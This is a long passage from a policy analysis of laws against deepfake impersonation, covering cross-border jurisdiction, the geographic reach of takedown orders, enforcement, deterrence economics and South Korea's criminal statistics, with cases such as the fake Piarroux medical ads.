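The exclusions would probably protect the resident in court, but a cautious platform would remove the clip long before any lawsuit. To get it back, the resident would need a notary and a platform willing to restore it. Three changes would remove much of the problem: requiring the complainant's belief to be reasonable, extending the relief for honest mistakes to platforms that reasonably took a clip for satire, and requiring platforms to restore a clip after a valid counter-notice if the complainant does not sue.

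NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content, but TikTok and YouTube support it. Large companies already have matching software and staff to handle notices, and a wrongful removal mainly hurts the uploader, so their support is weak evidence that the bill is safe for speech. The record industry's support is also weak evidence, although RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) also claims backing from the White House's legislative framework for AI.

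### Denmark's exception for satire

The satire exemption in Denmark's bill does not cover misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. If the mayor in the pothole video governed a Danish town, the video would easily qualify for the exemption, because it would endanger nobody even if everyone believed it. Embarrassing the mayor would not disqualify it, so the exemption is stronger than its critics might expect.

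Suppose the same resident posts a video in which the mayor says that the tap water is poisoned. Regular followers see a joke about the mayor's record on the waterworks, but other viewers rush to the shops or stop giving their children water. The exemption should not apply to this video, and few defenders of satire would object.

Election satire is a harder case. Three days before a council vote, the resident posts a clip in which the mayor abandons her campaign, ending with a joke about potholes. The resident's followers laugh, but somebody copies the clip to a local news group without the joke. Whether the clip seriously endangers an essential interest now depends on how many voters believe it, which the resident could not have known when posting it. The person who cut the joke has a much weaker claim to satire, and a court could treat the two posts differently, but a platform that receives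 a notice about both will probably see two nearly identical videos.

The resident has one fairly safe option, which is to label the clip clearly. A clear label ordinarily takes a clip outside the Danish right. It will also ruin some deadpan jokes, which is a real loss but a smaller one than losing the video. California's mistake was to dictate the size of the label's lettering.

Danish judges would also have to apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has been part of Danish law since 1992, so they could read "seriously endangers" narrowly. But most disputes will probably end with the platform's decision. The uploader can usually appeal to the platform under the Digital Services Act, but an appeal that succeeds a week later is of little use for a joke about an election three days away.

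## What can be done when the fake comes from another country?

In early October 2026, three ads imitating the television news on the French channel TF1 appeared on Facebook. The newsreader Anne-Claire Coudray seemed to interview Renaud Piarroux, head of parasitology at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital, about a miracle treatment for purging the body of parasites. Chauvin (2026) reports in *L'identité d'une célèbre présentatrice usurpée pour vous arnaquer* that AP-HP, the public hospital group for Paris, asked Meta to delete the ads and filed a criminal complaint for identity theft and deception. Altered versions appeared almost as soon as Meta had removed the first ones. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les deepfakes de médecins connus* reports that the British television doctor Hilary Jones hired an expert to hunt for similar fakes and found that they came back the next day under another name.

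Nobody appears to have said publicly who made the Piarroux ads, or where. Suppose the maker lives in Portugal, people in France, Belgium and Spain watched the ads, and Piarroux himself goes to court. He needs a court with power to hear the case, a law that the ads break, an order that covers the copies, and somebody willing to enforce it abroad.

### Which court may hear the case?

The EU's main regulation on jurisdiction, Brussels I bis, normally requires a claimant to sue an EU defendant in the defendant's country. For wrongs such as injury to reputation, the claimant may instead sue where the harmful event occurred, but that place is hard to identify when the harm comes from a video that people can open anywhere.

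The EU's Court of Justice adapted the rule to websites in *eDate* (2011), which joined two disputes. A man convicted of murdering an actor wanted an Austrian website to stop naming him, and the actor Olivier Martinez had sued the publisher of the Sunday Mirror over an online story that he was back with Kylie Minogue. The Court's summary, *Victims of infringements of personality rights by means of the internet* (2011), gives victims three options. They can sue for all the damage caused in the EU either in the member state where they have their "centre of interests", usually their home country, or in the one where the publisher is established. They can also sue in any member state where people could open the page, but only for the damage done there.

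Suppose the ads did Piarroux €20,000 of harm in France, €8,000 in Belgium and €2,000 in Spain. A court in Paris or Portugal could award the full €30,000, while a Belgian court could award only the €8,000.

A Belgian court also could not order anyone to take the video down. In *Bolagsupplysningen and Ilsjan* (2017), a Swedish trade association had blacklisted an Estonian company online and left up about 1,000 comments. The Court of Justice held that a request to correct or remove online content is "single and indivisible", so only a court that can rule on all the damage may grant it.

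In June 2026 the Court tightened the test for suing at home. A Polish resistance veteran had sued over a German television series that showed members of his wartime unit as antisemites. According to *The Court of Justice provides guidance on the rules of jurisdiction* (2026), he could not claim all his online damage in Poland because nothing in the series identified him as an individual. Piarroux easily meets this test because the ads copy his face and voice. But if scammers invent a doctor and dress him in an AP-HP coat, a real AP-HP doctor could not sue at home merely because he or she works there. The hospital group probably could, if its logo appeared.

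Marola (2026), in *The CJEU Rules in Idziski*, finds the resulting distinctions artificial. A local court may order a televised apology if the order has effect only in its own country, but it may not order an online apology limited in the same way, although online services routinely restrict material by country. The Court mentioned this geo-blocking technology for the first time in this line of cases but drew no conclusion from it. Marola still welcomes the Court's restraint, because allowing every local court to order its own online apology would split one dispute among many courts.

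If the maker lived outside the EU, French rules would decide whether a French court could hear the case. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French citizens bring almost any foreign defendant before a French court. Piarroux would therefore have little trouble suing in France, but courts elsewhere may disregard a judgment that rests only on the claimant's nationality.

### Which country's law applies?

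The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs most civil wrongs, but it excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation, because the EU's institutions could not agree on a rule that satisfied the press. Courts in each member state therefore apply their own country's rules to decide which law governs these cases.

A French court would apply the law of the country most closely connected with the wrong, which here is almost certainly France. German courts start with the law of the place where the defendant acted, but the claimant can choose the law of the place where the harm occurred if they do so early in the case. If someone in England made a fake of a German doctor and the doctor's lawyer forgot to make this choice, English law could apply, and it has no general image right.

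Meta serves Europeans through an Irish company, which complicates matters. *eDate* also held that an EU country may not, in principle, subject an online service to stricter requirements than the service faces in its home member state. *Jurisdiction in cases involving breaches of personality rights* (Iacino, 2012) reports that EU countries do not have to implement this principle as a rule about which country's law applies. So a French court can apply French law, but Meta could object if the result demanded more of it than Irish law does. That objection would be weak in a scam case, since fraud is illegal in Ireland too, but stronger if the claim relied only on the French right to one's image.

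The same principle limits platform duties. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose a general platform law on Google, Meta and TikTok, which all run their European services from Ireland. France therefore could not simply copy India's two-hour limit and apply it to Facebook.

Whether a likeness right counts as intellectual property also affects which law applies and where a victim can sue. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of national laws, describes Denmark's proposed right as intellectual property. Rome II does cover intellectual property, and applies the law of each country for which the claimant seeks protection, so a victim would have to argue the case under French law for French viewers and Belgian law for Belgian viewers. Copyright owners also can't sue at home for all their European losses merely because they live there. *Jurisdiction over Ubiquitous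 Copyright Infringements* (2026) asks whether they should be able to, and notes the opposing view that these rights are tied to each state's economic policy and belong in that state's courts. In the US the intellectual property label would help victims get past Section 230, but in Europe it could prevent them from bringing the whole case at home. Danes would avoid this problem if courts treated the Danish right as a personality right despite its place in the Copyright Act.

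No global treaty protects a person's likeness as the Berne Convention of 1886 protects copyright. Under Berne, more than 180 countries protect foreign authors' works as they protect their own citizens' works, meet certain minimum standards and require no registration. A French photographer can therefore rely on copyright in Japan or Brazil. Piarroux, the doctor whose face the scammers copied, has only whatever likeness right each country gives him. If the fake reuses real TF1 footage, TF1 may have a better claim abroad than he does.

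Treaties on performers' rights don't help him either, since they protect performances that people actually gave. Pavis, in *“Deepfakes”, “digital replicas” and performers’ rights*, a presentation for the UN agency WIPO, calls those rights both the best and the worst framework for protecting performers in the age of AI. WIPO held a session on synthetic media in November 2025 and said in the invitation that it would compare how countries handle disputes over voice and likeness. WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* (2026) followed a year later. Both events were discussions rather than treaty negotiations. A treaty would probably take a long time, as WIPO's copyright committee has had a treaty for broadcasters on its agenda since 1998.

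### How far does an order reach?

A platform can limit a removal to one country by looking up each viewer's internet address in a database that links addresses to places. To remove a video only in France, for example, it withholds the video from French addresses. Someone in France can still watch it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server abroad, and a French speaker in Brussels can watch it without one. Claimants therefore ask for worldwide orders.

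The EU's Court of Justice decided two cases on the issue within ten days in 2019. *Google v. CNIL* concerned the right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for one's name. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this right can apply even if the linked page is lawful. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such links worldwide. The Court held that EU law requires removal only from the search engine's versions for EU countries, along with measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions. It reasoned that many other countries do not recognise the right or balance it differently against access to information.

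In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, which lets courts order the removal of identical posts, the Court also held that EU law does not stop national judges from making these orders worldwide, within the limits of international law. The two rulings are compatible because in both the Court left national courts and authorities free to go further than EU law requires. The Digital Services Act later added that an order against illegal content should cover no more territory than is strictly necessary.

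Canada's Supreme Court went furthest in 2017, when it upheld, by seven to two, an order that Google remove Datalink's websites from its search results everywhere. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, had accused Datalink, a former distributor, of selling a copy of its product. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of its web pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink kept moving its offers to new pages. The court reasoned that Google had not shown that obeying the order would break another country's law, and that most countries would object to what Datalink was doing.

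Google then went to a federal court in California, which ruled that the Canadian order conflicted with Section 230 and that nobody could enforce it in the US. In 2018, Google asked the British Columbia court to lift the order because of this ruling. The judge refused, because the ruling freed Google from having to obey the order in the US but didn't forbid it to obey. A ruling like this therefore doesn't release a company from an order in another country where it has business at stake.

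In *Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), the Delhi High Court based the reach of its order on where the material was uploaded. The yoga teacher Swami Ramdev had complained about a video he considered defamatory. Facebook and the other platforms offered to block it in India but objected to removing it everywhere. The judge ordered them to remove worldwide any copies uploaded from India, and to block copies uploaded from elsewhere only for viewers in India. Facebook appealed. This approach gives a court a plausible reason to order worldwide removal, since the material was uploaded from its own territory. But it would do little for Piarroux, because a video uploaded from Portugal would be blocked only in France, and a scammer in France could use a VPN to appear to be abroad.

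An Australian court refused to order worldwide removal even though blocking posts only in Australia was imperfect. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts that showed the attack, and X hid them from users in Australia. The Commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone, since Australians could use a VPN to see them. In May 2024 Justice Geoffrey Kennett declined to extend a temporary order requiring this. The law required X to take "all reasonable steps", but he did not think this let an Australian regulator decide what people in other countries could see. The Commissioner dropped the case the next month.

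The argument against worldwide orders is that any country could issue them. If a French court can remove a video for viewers in Canada, so can a court in a country where mocking the president is a crime. Courts therefore have good reason to limit an order against a realistic political joke, such as the mayor's pothole announcement, to the country whose law it breaks. The argument is weaker for a fake medical endorsement, which hardly any country protects, and doesn't justify leaving one online in Belgium. A judge may not have to decide how far an order against a scam ad should reach, because Meta's own rules ban such ads everywhere and the company can enforce those rules worldwide.

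Even a worldwide order binds only the people it names. *The Law of Stop* observes that an order to delete a file may leave other people's copies intact, and that an order to destroy training data may leave the model trained on it working. If the Paris court ordered the Portuguese maker to delete the video, an accomplice with the cloned voice could still make another.

### Will another country enforce it?

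Enforcement is fairly simple within the EU. Piarroux could take a French judgment to Portugal and have officials there enforce it against the maker's property without first getting a Portuguese court's approval. Piarroux could do the same in Ireland with a judgment against Meta's Irish company. Portuguese judges could refuse enforcement only on a few grounds, such as a serious conflict with public policy.

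If the maker lives in Texas, US courts may refuse to enforce a foreign judgment under the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect American writers from foreign libel judgments. The act bars US courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or an American court would also have found the defendant liable. It defines defamation to include similar claims about false speech that causes emotional distress or puts someone in a false light, so it probably covers a claim over a faked interview.

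Piarroux might still win, because an American court could well find a person liable for inventing a doctor's endorsement of a quack cure. But the foreign court must also have had jurisdiction by American standards of due process, so a judgment would probably fail if the court's jurisdiction rested only on Piarroux's French nationality. A judgment against Meta's American parent would have a further problem, because the SPEECH Act requires foreign defamation judgments against online services to be consistent with Section 230.

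The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, the main recent treaty on enforcing foreign civil judgments, excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, so it would probably not cover a likeness claim brought on any of those grounds. The EU has joined the convention, while the US has signed but not ratified it.

### American resistance to foreign platform rules

The US government has also opposed foreign platform duties. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other responses to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In August the FTC's chairman warned more than a dozen companies that censoring Americans to comply with the Digital Services Act or Britain's Online Safety Act might break US consumer law.

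In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its public archive of advertisements was inadequate. Less than three weeks later, the US State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act, and four campaigners. The campaigners included the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which soon afterwards published the estimate that Grok had produced three million sexualised images, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse.

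In January 2026, when Britain was considering action against X over Grok, Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, said nothing was off the table if Britain banned X. The next month Reuters reported that the department was building a website where people in Europe and elsewhere could see material their governments had banned. If the website worked as described, it would make blocking by country less effective.

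None of this cancels European or British law. The Commission can still collect a fine from a company with offices and advertisers in the EU, although tariff threats may make it slower to impose one. The FTC's warning probably matters more to individual victims, because it gives a cautious company a reason to hide a fake only in the country whose law requires removal, rather than delete it for everyone. The effect on scam ads should be small, because the US government does not defend them. The US SAFE WEB Act lets the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies that investigate fraud.

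### Suing the maker or relying on the platform

Piarroux's chances depend mostly on who has a presence in a country whose courts or regulators can act.

| Situation | Likeness claim | Platform duty |
|---|---|---|
| Maker is known and lives in the EU | Can bring money and an enforceable order to stop | Removes reported copies but pays him nothing |
| Maker is known and lives in the US | An American court must approve the judgment | Works as above, perhaps only for viewers in the EU |
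| Maker is unknown; platform does business in the EU | No use against the maker until somebody identifies them | Works, but each new copy may need a new report |
| Maker is unknown; host does no business in the EU | Almost none | Fines are hard to collect, so regulators depend on other companies |

The third row probably describes the real Piarroux case. A platform duty also has its clearest advantage there, because the hospital could write to Meta at once without knowing which country the ads came from. The drawback is that AP-HP has to keep reporting altered versions while the scammer risks very little.

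A court can sometimes order a platform to identify the maker of a fake. After a YouTube channel published dozens of money-making videos in a clone of the actor Denis Podalydès's voice, a Paris court ordered Google to identify the channel's creator, according to OECD's *French Actor Denis Podalydès Sues Over AI-Generated Deepfake Voice on YouTube* (2026). Such an order is practical because Google does business in France. A channel that earns advertising money should also have given Google payment details, unlike a throwaway account. But if the creator is in a country that does not enforce French judgments, the name will be of little use to Podalydès.

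Neither tool does much for people who bought the fake cure, and fraud claims against a foreign seller are seldom worth bringing. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites FTC figures showing a median loss from cross-border fraud of between $141 and $511. Cross-border cases rose from under 1% of fraud reports in 1996 to more than 10% in 2023. The true share may be higher, because for 18% to 39% of the complaints the FTC received between 2019 and 2022, nobody could tell whether the fraud had crossed a border.

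### Services with no local presence

The Digital Services Act applies to any online service offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is. A service without an EU office must appoint a legal representative there, and regulators can hold that representative liable for breaches. If it appoints nobody, the regulator of any member state may act against it. But a forum with no European staff, bank account or advertisers can ignore these regulators.

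The British regulator Ofcom has already tried to enforce its rules against 4chan, an American message board. In August 2025, 4chan and another site sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that it had no authority over them. In October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. Ofcom would need an American court to enforce the fine, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign regulators' penalties.

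When a site is abroad, regulators can act against the companies it depends on. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers and app stores cut off access in Britain. French judges can order anyone able to stop the harm, including internet providers, to take steps. These powers apply to local companies, so they don't require cooperation from the country where the site is based.

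Blocking by internet providers is a crude remedy. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so a provider can generally see which site a customer visits but not which page, and has to block a whole forum to stop one video. Blocking a whole site is acceptable if it exists to sell nude fakes, but not if it is a large forum where somebody posted a single fake of a doctor. Many providers also block a site only by making their own address lookup service refuse its name, which a customer can avoid by switching to another lookup service in a phone's settings.

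When a fake promotes a scam, payment firms are often a better target than the account that posted it. Whoever made the Piarroux ads can replace a Facebook account in minutes, but a seller needs a bank or card processor to take money from French patients.

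## Which kinds of impersonation can each tool deter?

A law deters impersonation only if somebody decides not to make or publish a fake because of it. Laws can also reduce the number of people who see a fake, compensate the victim, or create a market in which performers sell licences for replicas of themselves. A law can do one of these things well and fail at the others. For example, removing one fake may do nothing to prevent the next.

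### What it takes to deter a maker

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than they could by using their time and money differently. In the simplest version, a penalty deters the maker of a fake if

*p* × *f* > *g*,

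where *p* is the probability that the maker ends up paying, *f* is the size of the penalty and *g* is what the maker gains from the fake after costs.

Suppose a victim can win $5,000, the fixed sum the NO FAKES Act sets for an individual. Suppose also, as a guess to give a sense of scale, that victims identify one maker in ten, sue one in five of those, and collect from half of those they sue. A maker then has a 1% chance of paying (10% × 20% × 50%) and an expected cost of $50. That would deter a prankster who values the joke at $20, but not a scammer who expects $2,000 from an advertisement. Deterring the scammer would take an award above $200,000 or a chance of paying above 40%.

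In theory, raising the award deters as well as raising the probability, and it costs the state much less. But a maker with $3,000 in the bank can't pay $200,000, so most of the extra penalty would never be collected. Becker also cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the US, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. A cheap way to identify uploaders, such as the subpoena in the NO FAKES Act, may therefore deter more people than a larger award would.

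Impersonators may want something other than money. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a London research institute that studies online harms, found that people who ask for sexual fakes want sexual gratification and power over the woman, and often want to humiliate her publicly. It counted 181 websites that undress people in uploaded photographs, which together have more than 40 million visitors a month. Some charge as little as $1 a picture, so even a passing grudge is enough of a motive to use them.

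### Why companies are easier to deter

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for a platform. Suppose handling a removal request properly costs a platform $10, and ignoring one risks the TAKE IT DOWN Act's maximum penalty of $53,088. The penalty then deters the platform if the chance of paying it is more than about 1 in 5,300. At the 1% chance assumed for the individual maker, the expected penalty is $531, or 53 times the cost of handling the request.

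A platform is also much easier to catch than an anonymous maker. It has an address, assets and lawyers who follow new laws. Victims all send their requests to it, so one investigation can cover thousands of people it ignored. Anonymous makers would have to be investigated separately, and each investigation would deter only the people who heard about it.

A platform may still not comply. Meta, for example, verified advertisers in Taiwan only when the fines there exceeded its profit. A company that expects the FTC never to bring a case under the TAKE IT DOWN Act can ignore the $53,088 penalty.

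The suppliers of sites that exist to share sexual fakes are also few and easy to find. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) describes research by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan on 88 such sites. The dominant suppliers were Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Protonmail. Cloudflare supplied the largest share of services, including hosting, and Google supplied security certificates and advertising space to most of the sites.

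A duty on suppliers would have to specify what each one controls, because a host can close a site but the author of free software usually can't. Google replied that it could not investigate without a list of the sites. WordPress said that it makes open-source software and does not host the sites. Farid answered that the related service WordPress.com does host websites.

Suppliers also differ in how much they have to lose from legal action. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe one forum that ignores removal requests. Its registration and hosting records point to Belize, and it uses several registrars and often changes providers. Another site in their study shares similar content but uses a Dutch registrar and publishes a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host. This suggests that the second site, unlike the first, takes the possibility of court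 action seriously.

Some evidence suggests that large companies respond to pressure. ISD easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but the apps no longer appeared in the same searches in June. ISD concludes that both companies had acted. They may have been reacting to regulators, bad publicity from earlier research or both, so the change can't be credited to any one law.

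### South Korea's criminal law

South Korea has gone further than most countries in punishing individuals. It made sexual deepfakes a specific offence in June 2020, and police had arrested 248 people by November 2021, according to Lee's *Deepfake and Acquaintance Abuse Punishments Surge*. In August 2024 police began a crackdown after the discovery of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual fakes of women they knew. In October parliament removed the need to prove that a maker intended to distribute the fake, and made it a crime to possess or view one, as The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) explains.

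The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) has the longest series of figures, which counts sexual deepfake videos sent to the state's online content regulator for review.

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 | 23,109 | 15,808 | 17,378 |

The count fell by 32% in the first full year after the amendment, but if the 2026 pace continues, this year's total will be about 26,000, 13% above the 2024 peak. The earlier law evidently didn't stop the growth either. Making such videos for distribution was already a crime while the count rose twelvefold between 2021 and 2024.

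Deterrence may explain little of the fall in 2025, because the 2024 figure was unusually high. Asia Economy's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* shows that reports to the police rose from 1.85 a day to 12.66 a day in the first four weeks of the crackdown. Offending is unlikely to have risen sevenfold in a month, so most of the increase probably came from victims who now thought the police would listen. In October 2024 the police said arrests had slowed the crime after a peak of 17.57 reports a day, according to Asia Economy's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. But reports would also have dropped as the scandal left the news.

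Other changes pushed the count up. In April 2025 the government opened a national centre that takes reports around the clock and helps get material deleted, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* (2025). Better reporting raises the number of known videos even if people make fewer of them. AI tools also became cheaper and better throughout the period. No comparable country lacked the law, so nobody can say how many videos there would have been without it.

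A low chance of being caught doesn't fully explain the disappointing figures. Even in 2023, police made arrests in 48% of recorded cases of fake sexual material, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). During the year-long crackdown that ended in October 2025, they solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported cybersex crimes of all kinds, or 77%, according to The Korea Herald. If only one victim in ten went to the police, a 48% arrest rate would still give each offender about a 5% chance of arrest, five times the 1% assumed above for a civil claim.

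But a penalty deters only people who know about it and take it seriously. Nearly half of the 3,557 suspects in the crackdown were teenagers. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, quotes a Seoul police officer who said that many young suspects treated the fakes as entertainment among friends and did not realise that making them was a serious offence. These teenagers expected almost no penalty, whatever the statute said. In Becker's model, education can reduce offending without any change in punishment. Lessons in schools might therefore reduce offending more than longer sentences would.

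Officials also had trouble with services outside the country, which answered only 58% of the 26,697 data requests from Korean police. Jung quotes the regulator's staff as saying that overseas sites rarely remove anything. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, adds that the bots that make fakes on Telegram leave little information about who runs them. It links the limits of pursuing offenders one by one to the country's growing interest in regulating platforms and infrastructure.

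### After a site closes

After MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, posting increased on other sites that host sexual fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated that over the next five months, 4chan's board for adult requests received about 3,300 more posts a week than it would have otherwise, a large forum's deepfake section received 737 more, and the AI section of a third site received 103 more.

Some of this increase must come from MrDeepfakes users moving to other sites, so the total number of posts might not have grown at all. But MrDeepfakes averaged only about 134 posts a week over its seven years. The extra 737 posts on one forum are more than five times that average, so displacement alone is unlikely to explain them, although MrDeepfakes was probably busier towards the end and a post may not mean the same thing on every site. General growth in AI tools could explain much of the rest, because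 the comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, which had less to gain from those tools. 4chan's figures are also harder to interpret because the site had just recovered from an outage of nearly two weeks.

The researchers also read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for sexual fakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posts often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. A victim who found such a post might be able to guess who wrote it, because few people have both the photograph and the motive. But she would need records from 4chan to prove it.

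Earlier shutdowns had similar results. Two large sex-advertising sites closed in 2018 after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, both the number of advertisements and the traffic to offshore sites had risen, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

Shutting down a site can still help the people whose pictures were on it. In September 2026, after a single complaint, the Manhattan district attorney seized the domains of 12 sites that sold sexual fakes of about 1,200 people. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that nobody had been charged and that the prosecutor acknowledged many more sites were operating. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, measured part of the benefit. He had searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members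 of the EU's national parliaments and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. Seizing eight domains removed all the exposure of 19 of these 147 people, about 13%.

The benefit was sometimes incomplete. More than a month after the seizure of another large site, Shultz found 47 records from it in Google's results. Search results can't show the pictures once the site is gone, but they still show a politician's name beside the word "deepfake".

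Shultz also found that politicians in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed than those elsewhere, and attributes this to weak enforcement. Other explanations are possible. Many makers live outside the politician's country, so its criminal law may not deter them. Old fakes stay online after a new law takes effect, and governments may be more likely to legislate where the problem is already bad. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but it provides no evidence that passing a statute is enough by itself.

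### Matching the tools to the fakes

These results all concern sexual fakes. No comparable before-and-after study appears to exist for the other three kinds, so conclusions about them must rely more on the deterrence model.

**Intimate deepfakes.** A likeness right will deter few people who make intimate deepfakes, because the fakes cost almost nothing to make, the makers are hard to identify and many have no money to pay damages. Criminal law is more likely to deter a classmate or former partner, if the offender knows about it and the police take it seriously. Platform duties won't change the motives of someone who wants to humiliate a woman, since the damage may be done within an hour. But they can change how the companies that spread the pictures behave, and duties on app stores, hosts and payment firms make deepfake tools harder to find and use.

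**Scam advertisements.** Scammers work for money, so reducing an ad's reach can deter them in a way that it can't deter a vengeful classmate. Suppose an advertising account earns a scammer $200 a day and the platform closes it after five days, when it has earned $1,000. If the platform instead closes accounts after one day and each new one needs a verified identity that costs $300, the scammer loses $100 per account. No court has to find the scammer for this to work. But scammers will move to countries where identities are still cheap, as the displacement from Taiwan suggests. A likeness right adds little against an unknown scammer, although it can give Martin Wolf a claim against a platform that ignores him.

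**Cloned performances.** Likeness rights are strongest here because many of the people who want a singer's voice are companies that can be identified and can pay damages. An advertiser that faces a 50% chance of paying $100,000 for cloning a voice without permission should be willing to pay up to $50,000 for a licence. An anonymous fan with a 1% chance of paying $5,000 would offer no more than $50, and few singers would bother to negotiate for that. The same statute can therefore create a licensing market among studios and advertisers while having almost no effect on anonymous uploads, which only removal or the loss of royalties can discourage. Sony's count of takedown requests rose by about 80% in the year to March 2026, after Tennessee's ELVIS Act was in force, but the rise may partly reflect more searching by Sony.

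**Political fakes.** Neither tool deters these well. An anonymous account achieves its aim before polling day, and a judgment a year later doesn't undo the vote. A campaign that puts its name on an advertisement is easy to sue, but an award of $25,000 adds only 5% to the cost of a $500,000 advertisement. The same award would frighten a resident who makes a satirical video of the mayor. Damages could therefore silence lawful speech by amateurs while well-funded campaigns treat the awards as an expense. Quick removal can limit the harm from a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn or a false polling date, and it puts little lawful speech at risk.

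| | Deterring the maker | Reducing reach | Compensating the victim | Creating a licensing market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes | Criminal law, if offenders know about it | Platform duties on mainstream services; action against suppliers elsewhere | Likeness right, if the maker is known and solvent | Not wanted |
| Scam advertisements | Advertiser checks that make accounts unprofitable | Platform duties | Likeness right pays the person imitated; fraud law and bank refunds serve the person deceived | Small, for genuine endorsements |
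| Cloned performances | Likeness right against companies; little against anonymous uploaders | Platform duties | Likeness right | Likeness right |
| Political fakes | Weak under either tool | Platform duties, with a risk to lawful speech | Likeness right or defamation, usually after the vote | Rarely relevant |

### Rights, duties or both?

The best argument for relying on likeness rights alone is that a court decides before anybody pays. The speaker can defend a parody, and a platform doesn't have to guess whether it is lawful. The right also gives its holder something to sell, which was Judge Frank's reason for recognising a right of publicity in 1953. Civil-liberties groups that fear a "heckler's veto" also favour courts over complaints, though they mostly oppose a broad new likeness right. The argument works for a dispute like Bette Midler's with Ford, but it fails when nobody knows who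 made the fake. The Korean figures suggest that even police who can demand records often can't get them from abroad.

Supporters of duties alone can point out that most harmful fakes already break some law, so a new right adds little if platforms ignore existing laws. The Dutch justice minister made the point about existing law in 2025 when rejecting a right like Denmark's. Duties also put the cost of complying on companies that can afford it, not on a victim such as a schoolgirl. But a duty doesn't compensate the victim or give a singer anything to license. It also acts too late to prevent most fakes, and Shultz argues that removing content cannot reach people who make it with tools on their own computers. The EU's ban on nudification tools is meant to act earlier, but it can't recall software that people have already downloaded.

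Denmark's culture ministry favours combining a likeness right, which defines what is illegal, with the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to respond. ISD wants a wider combination of platform accountability, pressure on payment systems and prevention. It argues that operators exploit whichever part of the system is not being monitored. For example, some sites display familiar payment logos but send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries.

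When the two tools are combined, any vagueness in the likeness right gives platforms a reason to remove lawful posts. The harm is small for intimate deepfakes and modest for cloned songs, since a wrongly removed track can return a week later and still reach most of its audience. A joke about a political candidate may be worthless by then, so combining a broad likeness right with a fast removal duty risks the most harm in political impersonation, where the combination deters least.
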